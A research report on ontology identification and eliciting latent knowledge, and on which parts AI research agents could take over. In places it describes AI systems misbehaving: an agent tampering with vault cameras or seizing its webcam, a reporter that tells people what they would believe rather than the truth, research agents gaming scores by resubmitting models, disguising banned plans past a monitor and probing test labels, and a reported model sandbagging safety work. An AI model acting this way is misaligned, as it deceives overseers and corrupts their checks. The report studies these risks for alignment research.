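# Preparing the ground for ontology identification before AI research assistants can do the work

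## What ontology identification asks for, and what could be prepared in advance

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's representation of the world correspond to given human concepts. An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or AI system uses to represent the world. Engineers choose the concepts in a program they write by hand, but when a system learns from data, training shapes its concepts. The engineers understand the system's inputs and outputs, but mostly don't understand the large array of numbers in between. If they want to ask the system whether a patient is alive, or give it a goal about patients, they need to know which of those numbers, if any, stand for "patient" and "alive".

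The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that two models can agree on everything anyone could observe and still have quite different internal structure. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this point to the difficulty of ontology identification. Since such models predict equally well, confirming that a system predicts well is not enough to check a translation (a proposed map from the system's internal states to statements in human concepts). Two thought experiments, both involving diamonds, have shaped most of the discussion.

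### An agent that makes diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple, to avoid disputes about human values. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's score is the number of such atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power, which removes the practical difficulties.

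Suppose its programmers know about atoms but have never heard of nuclei. They build the agent so that every hypothesis it considers is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is a basic token, written as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

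Later the agent sees experimental results that only nuclear physics explains. The programmers would like it to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to carry on making diamond, but nothing in the design makes it do so. All of the agent's hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms, so the simplest one that fits the data contains a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer, and we can't predict what that would look like from our side.

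Defining the goal by what the webcam shows ties it to a data format that stays the same when theories of physics change, but it also lets an agent succeed by seizing the webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds.

The example combines two kinds of ignorance. The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they may know this but be unable to find diamond in the agent's model. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies the Arbital article, describes these as binding a goal to an unknown territory and to an unknown map. The unknown map is likely to cause trouble much earlier, because discoveries in fundamental physics are rare, whereas a learning system may reorganise its representations whenever it finds a more efficient encoding. A programmer who had located "carbon" by showing the system graphite and diamond, and watching which parts became active, would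 then have to start again. In the extreme case there may be no general rule for where to look. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its sense data, could end up relying on a program that simulates an entire civilisation whose members predict the webcam's input, in which case any diamond in the program would be somewhere in the civilisation's thoughts.

Comments below the Arbital article raise the serious objection that the problem may be an artefact of the example. Making diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, a method that looks like a dead end anyway. Whatever process first taught a system what a word refers to could presumably teach it again after the physics changed. This objection applies to the example with hard-coded atoms, but much less to the other example, where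 nobody writes the model by hand and people teach the system with labelled cases.

### A diamond in a vault

That example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer.

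A vault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the vault's many sensors and actuators. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage because many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

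A plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted footage would look excellent. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must somewhere represent the picture and the theft; otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. People need a way to get that information out of the system. Christiano and colleagues favour adding cameras, which would help, but a capable enough planner might find ways around those too.

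So people attach a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal states. They can supply reliable answers only for episodes they understand. They might therefore train the reporter on episodes in which a weak AI system runs the vault, so that any tampering is blatant, and hope that it also answers correctly in the hard ones.

This training could produce at least two quite different reporters. One is the direct translator, which reports what the predictor's internal states represent as true. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a thief's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the phrase that fits. The other is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a human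 observer would conclude from them, and reports that.

The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" Tampering here means a false picture of the diamond that is good enough to fool the people who write the labels.

| Diamond | Camera | Footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Intact | Diamond | Yes (right) | Yes | Yes |
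| Gone | Intact | Empty pedestal | No (right) | No | No |
| Present | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (right) | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only when the diamond is gone but the footage doesn't reveal this, and in those cases the human label is wrong. If people leave such episodes out of the training set, both reporters score perfectly, so the data doesn't favour either. If people include a few by mistake, training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Changing the question does not help much. If the reporters were asked whether the footage shows what is really happening, they would also differ when the diamond is present but the footage is false, but people would mislabel those cases too.

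Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody has a good argument that training wouldn't produce the human simulator, though they don't claim that it would. All the remedies they considered ran into counterexamples, at least in theory.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction from the toy vault to language models, which may have internal features that track the truth while training fits their outputs to what an evaluator can currently observe. The paper points to earlier work that found truth-related directions in models' internal activations without using labels. That work is evidence that the knowledge is often there to elicit, but it doesn't show which kind of reporter ordinary training produces.

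ELK and ontology identification overlap but are not the same problem. When ARC announced the ELK report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification. The report uses "ontology identification" more narrowly, for the special case where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model, that model corresponds somehow to the human one, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. ELK also covers messier predictors, such as ones that run their own learning or optimisation internally. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

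### Answers, goals and maps

People who say they want ontology identification solved may want rather different things.

In some versions of ontology identification, including the vault example, the goal is to get answers to questions. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit these to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. They would include a case where a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one where a thief replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. The system's own concepts can be arbitrarily strange. A system that represents the world as constantly changing fields should still answer "yes" when someone asks whether this is the chair they sat in a minute ago, unless somebody has since replaced it with a lookalike. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers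 might be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who stay safe can work out the harder questions later. This depends on several further assumptions, including that an AI system can keep people safe relatively easily even while it pursues complex plans.

Others want a goal that keeps its meaning while the ontology changes, as in the diamond-making agent. De Blanc (2011) gave this problem an early formal treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent has a utility function U that assigns a value to each state of its old model. When a new model replaces the old one, U is undefined on the new states. De Blanc proposes finding a function φ from new states to old ones and valuing each new state s at U(φ(s)). If φ gives probabilities over old states, the value of s is the average of U weighted by those probabilities. He chooses φ together with a second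 function, from old states to new ones, so that each model can replace the other as accurately as possible in predicting observations and the effects of actions.

De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The old model has four cells and the agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end, but the corridor turns out to have five cells. The best φ his program found maps the new end cells to the old end cells and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle ones. The goal moves to the new right-hand end, where most people would put it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

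Even a perfect φ would leave some questions open. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether to treat carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees count as persons. Once people learn that minds have parts, they must decide how much to value a creature that has some of those parts. That is a decision about values, which inspecting a model can't settle.

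The most ambitious aim is a full map between the system's concepts and ours. Whether such a map exists depends on the concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about when it must. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with their own hidden variable, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that variable is known. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when Alice's variable can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

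Bob's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so if Alice's variable can be recovered from either observation alone, Bob's must determine it. Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if hers can be recovered from each observation. Temperature is the standard example. Either of two separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the microscopic details of the two chunks are unrelated. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

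Variables like this do not always exist, though, and proving that a function exists does not locate it inside a neural network. Researchers also disagree about how much human and machine concepts will differ in practice. Wentworth and Lorell see convergence as largely the default, citing how few examples children need to learn a word and how much recognisable structure researchers find in neural networks. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which part of a system's thinking matches nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. Both could be right if most concepts match but a few important ones do not.

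From here on, this report deals mainly with answers and maps. Making goals survive a change of ontology requires some kind of map first, and it also raises the question of what to value.

### Solving the problem early, or preparing to hand it over

In 2021 it was natural to assume that human researchers would do this work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, now describe using AI agents for a growing share of alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI. They also warn that much of the research is hard to supervise, so even agents that aren't trying to sabotage it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives ontology identification as an example of serial work. It has a central bottleneck that nobody understands well enough to split up, so running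 many agents at once would speed it up less than it would a batch of separate experiments. Christiano and colleagues had already considered the hope that weaker AI systems would solve alignment themselves, and argued that human work in advance would make it easier to delegate the rest, but this leaves open what sort of work humans should do.

One strategy is to solve the problem beforehand through worst-case theory, the search for a method that works however the AI system represents the world. Researchers propose a method, look for a plausible case in which it fails, and start again if they find one.

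The other strategy is groundwork. People write precise problem statements, build testbeds (sets of models and questions for scoring methods of finding translations), and set acceptance criteria, the tests a translation must pass before anyone relies on it. Research assistants, meaning AI agents that carry out research tasks with little human help, then do most of the remaining work.

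## Checking which parts of the work AI agents can already do

As of December 2026, AI agents can do a good deal of alignment research on their own if a computer can score the result. There is much less evidence that they can choose a good question or tell whether an answer to a vague question is right.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct or code works. Reasonable experts may disagree on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of results implies. Ontology identification involves both kinds. Proving a lemma about two probabilistic models is crisp, but deciding whether a reporter's answers are true in episodes that nobody can check is among the fuzziest tasks in research.

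### Fixing failures that already have benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior. These were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

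For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks to improve. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark no better than before got zero.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program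 scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

Scores improved on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Using varied benchmarks seems to have mattered, since agents that optimised for only one did not find a method that generalised.

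For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, each had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and each had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers achieved 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

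Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that the models also got worse at following instructions after being retrained for each of the ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every drop was within the margin of error, but a model could lose about 11 to 13 points before failing the check, so passing it rules out only a large drop.

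A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, though a few agents disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods depended on cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. By contrast, they name eliciting latent knowledge as an alignment task that is hard to supervise. Their results therefore show what agents might do for ontology identification once somebody has built a good test, but give little evidence of whether agents could build that test.

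### Learning from an unreliable teacher

An earlier experiment looks more like the vault. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a weak model that makes some mistakes when labeling data, and asked them to use its labels to train a stronger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A method's score is how much it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and that target. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chat responses people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on the older Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

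One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Without using any labels, the probe found a direction in the activations that seemed to separate true from false. The weak labels then determined which end of the direction meant "true", and the agent gave more weight to training examples where the probe and the labels agreed. People have proposed much the same technique for finding out what a model knows, so agents can evidently adopt it and improve on it. But Wen and colleagues had the correct labels for the test data and used a program to score every submission against them, whereas nobody has correct labels for the episodes that matter in the vault.

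Even without access to those labels, the agents found ways around the task that none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it didn't need the weak teacher. Agents also worked out some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

The methods didn't always transfer to new settings either. The researchers tried two of them on new data, and one worked on both maths and coding while the other worked only on maths. A third test, with a production model and Anthropic's own training system, gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they set it up badly. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

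The two experiments gave different results on how much human steering helps. In the earlier one, agents did much better when each started from a different research direction. In the later one, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and found similar results. The newer agents may need less help, but the tasks also differed.

### Finding a concept inside a model

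*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a small version of ontology identification. The agent gets a human concept and has to find the part of a language model that represents it.

The parts in question are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

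h ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

where b is a constant, d_f is the direction that belongs to feature f, and z_f is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the z_f are zero at any moment. The dictionary here had 131,072 features, for one layer of a model called Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 concepts included Portuguese text, tax filings and reports of clinical symptoms. An agent wrote texts with and without the concept, saw which features responded, and submitted one.

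Tan and colleagues checked whether the feature was among the most active when the concept was present, and whether it stayed inactive on confusable texts, such as English sentences about Portuguese. They also tested steering by adding some of d_f to the activations and checking whether the model's output moved towards the concept. Overall, the best agent scored 65.8, against 85.6 for features that human experts had picked. Agents came close to the experts at distinguishing the concept from similar ones (92.9 against 98.9) but fell far behind on steering (31.5 against 57.8). The steering gap matters for a translation because a feature can be active in every test text that contains a concept and still play little part in how the model uses that concept.

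Agents often designed good tests but misread the results. While looking for the concept of a cat, Claude Opus 5 found that a promising feature also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic", and rightly rejected it for detecting a string of letters. But while looking for Portuguese, it wrote the same sentence in three languages and then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81).

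The benchmark also leaves out much of the problem. Somebody has already chosen the concepts, and the task assumes that a single feature can stand for each. The experts' picks are a reference point, not ground truth. However, scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so the stronger models released later in the autumn would probably do better.

### Choosing directions and judging results

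None of these experiments required an agent to decide what was worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can tell a strong research proposal from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which researchers were strongly confident in their preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

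Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so even a score of 60% is less than two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, performed near chance. The advances that made recent models much better at mathematics and programming have not obviously helped here. Still, the test is small, and it measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would work.

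Training does seem to improve judgement of a more local kind. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to choose between two directions partway through a long task, and the right answer comes from the record of what happened next. Advice from a model trained on such choices raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Ontology identification has few such recorded outcomes to learn from, because nobody finds out whether a translation was right in cases people can't check.

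Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two whole research questions. The questions came from unpublished papers, so that agents couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had written the papers reviewed the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus GPUs and full access to the web.

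The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which was more than most of the study's collaborators had expected. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half their budget for running the model unused.

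One of their mistakes would be especially harmful in ontology identification. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from the model's internal states, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An agent looking for a concept could just as easily try a handful of probes, find that they all failed, and report that the model doesn't represent the concept.

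Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures.

Agents did very well on the ten alignment failures and very badly on these two open-ended questions because only the alignment failures came with a score. With the score, agents could see after every attempt whether they were making progress. On the open-ended questions they had only critical reviews to go by, and they made poor use of them.

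It may also be that existing methods were enough for the alignment failures. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach that builds on published work. Epoch's task, by contrast, needed a new idea. If ontology identification also needs one, a good testbed may not be enough for agents to solve it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

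### When human judgement is the only check

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is more dangerous than human research where human judgement is the only check, even though human researchers also make many errors of judgement.

One argument is that if people are systematically wrong about some kind of question, rewarding agents for work that people approve of will teach the agents the same errors. This training will remove the errors that people notice, leaving those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents will make some mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce work much faster than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece.

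Having more studies doesn't necessarily help. Ten papers may all support the same conclusion while relying on one mistaken assumption, and agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Anyone who treats those papers as independent evidence will end up far too confident. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment people might deploy a dangerous system before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse once agents design their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric spreads to all later work that optimises for that metric.

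This could go wrong in ontology identification if research assistants learn to propose translations that people approve of. People approve of answers that fit what they can see, and a human simulator gives those answers. The assistants could settle on human simulators without intending to deceive anyone, and their reviewers would find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that some AI-generated arguments may rest on concepts foreign to people. Reviewers would then need a translation of the argument before they could use it to check a translation of the model.

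These are only possibilities, and some evidence points the other way. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as human experts, but they reviewed only two papers, both bad, so we don't know whether they would have recognised a good one. Both examples come from ordinary machine-learning research, where another experiment can settle most disputes, and it is harder to settle a disagreement about what a model knows in a case nobody can check.

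Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave sabotage out of their argument, but OpenAI has reported a model covertly underperforming on safety research tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) mentions that report and proposes a single, broad benchmark for AI safety research, made up of tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as auditing games or making a model resist jailbreaks. A contest in estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, discussed later in this report, would also qualify. The benchmark would show which tasks people can safely delegate to which models, and it might reveal when a model does suspiciously badly. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, so the benchmark would help most with the parts of ontology identification that are already well defined.

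### Rating the parts of ontology identification

Proofs are probably the easiest part to delegate. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right, for under $3 per problem on average. Finding a checkable answer is not quite the same as proving a lemma, but an AI system has also disproved one of ARC's own conjectures. Other people can check a proof without trusting its author, though they still have to make sure that the lemma is the one they meant to prove.

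The table rates how well the evidence supports delegating each part of the work. A weak rating means nobody has shown agents doing the task well, though they may be able to. "Direct" means researchers tested something close to the task. "Inference" means the rating is based on results or an argument from other kinds of work.

| Task | Nearest evidence | Support for delegating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
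| Proving or refuting a precisely stated lemma | Physics problems with checkable answers; the disproof of ARC's conjecture | Strong | Inference |
| Improving a method against a trusted score | Ten alignment failures; learning from a weak teacher | Strong, if people watch for gaming and no new idea is needed | Inference |
| Running probes to find candidate features | Near-expert scores at telling 20 concepts from their lookalikes | Fairly strong | Direct, for single features |
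| Interpreting what the probes show | Misread measurements; poor steering | Weak | Direct, for single features |
| Choosing what to investigate | Near-chance judgements of proposals; two rejected papers | Weak | Inference |
| Designing metrics | People chose and checked the benchmarks in the successful experiments | Weak | Inference |
| Deciding what counts as a correct translation | No experiment; the argument about errors that reviewers miss | Very weak | Inference |

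## Choosing work that keeps its value once assistants arrive

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a neural network, could reasonably worry that now is the wrong time to do this work. AI agents will probably soon do much of it far more quickly, and if people can use those agents safely without having the results first, the work can wait. The same goes for searching for new drugs by hand when AI that discovers drugs is on its way, because the extra effort helps only until the AI arrives.

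Astronomers once worked out a simple version of this argument for computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a very long calculation on a fixed budget, at a time when the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine, then waiting w months before buying one gives a total time of

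w + N × 2^(−w/18)

Waiting leads to an earlier finish whenever a calculation would take more than 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, if started immediately. A four-year calculation would finish about six months sooner if the astronomers waited 16 months before starting it.

Unlike faster computers, AI agents may need earlier research to make their work possible. The best work to do early is work that agents can't yet do safely but that will let them do a lot more once it's done. For example, it may be hard to use AI to work out what should count as a good explanation of a network's behaviour. Once people have a precise definition, agents can search for explanations that meet it. Causal scrubbing is one attempt at such a definition. It tests an explanation by replacing the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the network still behaves the same way. The equivalent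 task in ontology identification is to define what makes a translation correct.

However, it is hard to develop concepts without doing experiments. People find out what is wrong with a definition of "good explanation" by trying to explain real networks, and doing the job by hand also gives them a better idea of how to automate it. So some experiments are worth doing now even though agents could do them better later. But a researcher who mainly wants to test a definition will choose different experiments, and probably fewer of them.

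The other reservation is that forecasts of what AI will automate first are unreliable. Anyone who plans around them should probably keep a mix of projects close to the one they would choose if no automation were coming. They can still shift the mix somewhat, because some guesses about automation are better than others.

### Cheap experiments make good measures more valuable

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work that AI might take over into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research improves our understanding of what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is engineering on a particular AI system, such as auditing its training data.

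He counts designing metrics as conceptual work. In practice, the same people usually design the metric and run the experiments, and the metric is often the hardest part. But agents could plausibly automate everything else first, because running alignment experiments takes much the same abilities as running other AI experiments, and companies are already building agents for that. If experiments become plentiful before agents are good at conceptual work, specifying which numbers the experiments should measure or improve becomes more important.

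A bad metric could do harm. Cotton-Barratt points out that people might be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring how aligned a system is. Optimising for their best metric could then give a worse result than following their best guess about training. Similarly, if agents try ten thousand reporters against a weak test, the winner may be the one that best exploits the test, and people might have done better with a single reporter they had thought about carefully.

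Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people can check whether a clear number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a fairly weak record of reaching agreement that way. He expects conceptual research to be the hardest kind to automate safely.

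Whether work counts as conceptual research in this sense depends on how people can check it. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count, because experiments and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith does count the original work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Conceptual questions can also become empirical ones. As models improved, researchers became able to test ideas about deception that they could previously only argue about. Researchers can bring about this change deliberately by building a testbed. For example, whether a method finds the right translation is a conceptual question until somebody builds a model whose correct translation they know, which lets them score the method. People still have to judge whether the testbed resembles the systems they care about, so an acceptance criterion can't consist of a testbed score alone.

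Hobbhahn (2025) argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that asking an AI system to "solve alignment" is far too vague. He thinks people may have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one, so they will need a large set of measures that hold up when agents try to game them. He also suggests writing up many well-scoped projects for agents to carry out later, but thinks this suits research that splits into parallel pieces better than research where each step depends on the last. Ontology identification is mostly serial work, so a stockpile of project descriptions would probably help it less than a good measure would.

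Hobbhahn thinks the main preparation for entirely new approaches to interpretability is to get extremely clear about how to evaluate them. He adds that people have struggled with this for about five years. If he is right, the task is valuable and agents are unlikely to find it easy, but expecting a person to finish it in a few months seems optimistic.

### Reasons for working early or late

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) discusses timing more broadly. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the more likely researchers are to choose the wrong problem or approach, or to do something that others would have done anyway with better tools.

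Some work is worth more when done early. This includes changing direction, learning a lasting skill, recruiting people who will do more work later, and starting projects with many stages that people have to complete in order. Ord's rough judgement was that specific research done in 2014 quite plausibly had less than a tenth of the value it would have had later, while work on direction or growth could be worth ten times as much. He thought some early technical work was still worthwhile, mainly because it shows people which direction to take or helps the field grow.

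Ord was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, and AI research assistants are much closer than that. People preparing for them can study models that are probably quite similar to them, so they are less likely to prepare for the wrong thing. But they are also much more likely to do work that an assistant would have done anyway.

His point about stages applies to ontology identification, where someone may have to propose a definition, find a counterexample and repair the definition several times before it is worth building a testbed around. But he felt least sure of this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested that people need a head start of at most a couple of years.

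### Estimating the value of a task

A simple formula brings these considerations together. The value of doing a task now is

V = bT + pA + E + L

Here T is the number of years between finishing the task and the arrival of assistants that could do it, and b is the benefit per year during that time. A is what the result would be worth after they arrive, and p is the chance that they wouldn't deliver a version people can check. E is the value of having the result on the day assistants arrive instead of waiting for them to produce it. L is the effect on other work that people delegate, such as a better method that agents find because they have a sound score to aim for. L should leave out whatever the agents would have achieved with their own version, to avoid double counting.

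The word "check" matters in the definition of p because people won't know whether to rely on an assistant's acceptance criterion, even an excellent one, if nobody can tell that it is excellent.

Suppose a researcher has six months and three options, and assistants arrive one year after the researcher finishes. The researcher could prove a lemma about when two probabilistic models must share a variable, build a testbed from a small model in which they know where a concept is stored, or write an acceptance criterion for reporters that will help people approve plans. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units.

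| Invented figures | Lemma | Testbed | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year before assistants arrive (b) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefit afterwards (A) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no checkable result from assistants (p) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p × A | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Value of having it earlier (E) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on other delegated work (L) | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total when T = 1 | 8 | 15 | 17 |

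The lemma gets the highest benefit per year because other theorists can build on it immediately. It gets little credit once assistants arrive, since an agent could probably prove it in days and people could check the proof. A testbed helps human researchers compare methods now, and it takes a while to build, so having one ready saves time. Few people need an acceptance criterion until there are translations they might rely on, but a mistake in it could then affect every translation they accept.

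The ranking depends heavily on when assistants arrive:

| Years until assistants arrive (T) | Lemma | Testbed | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 2 | 14 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 21 |

The criterion is the best choice if assistants arrive within about 20 months, the testbed if they arrive between then and four and a half years, and the lemma if they arrive later. A researcher who thinks one year and five years are equally likely should average the two rows, which gives 20 for the lemma, 23 for the testbed and 19 for the criterion. The testbed has the highest average even though it isn't the best choice in either case, so uncertainty about dates can favour a less extreme plan.

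So far we have assumed the same arrival date for all three tasks, which is unrealistic. Agents can already prove many precisely stated results, so for many lemmas T is close to zero and the total is about 2. If the lemma is one of these, it comes last however long agents take to get good at the other two tasks. Deciding which lemma is worth proving is a separate task with its own arrival date.

Assistants may also arrive gradually. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, disputes forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutions. If that is right, capable agents could exist for some time before they produce much usable research, which makes results that help people in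 the meantime more valuable. Relatedly, Hobbhahn argues that AI doesn't much speed up preparations that need a company's approval or a large share of its computing power, so it makes sense to start them early.

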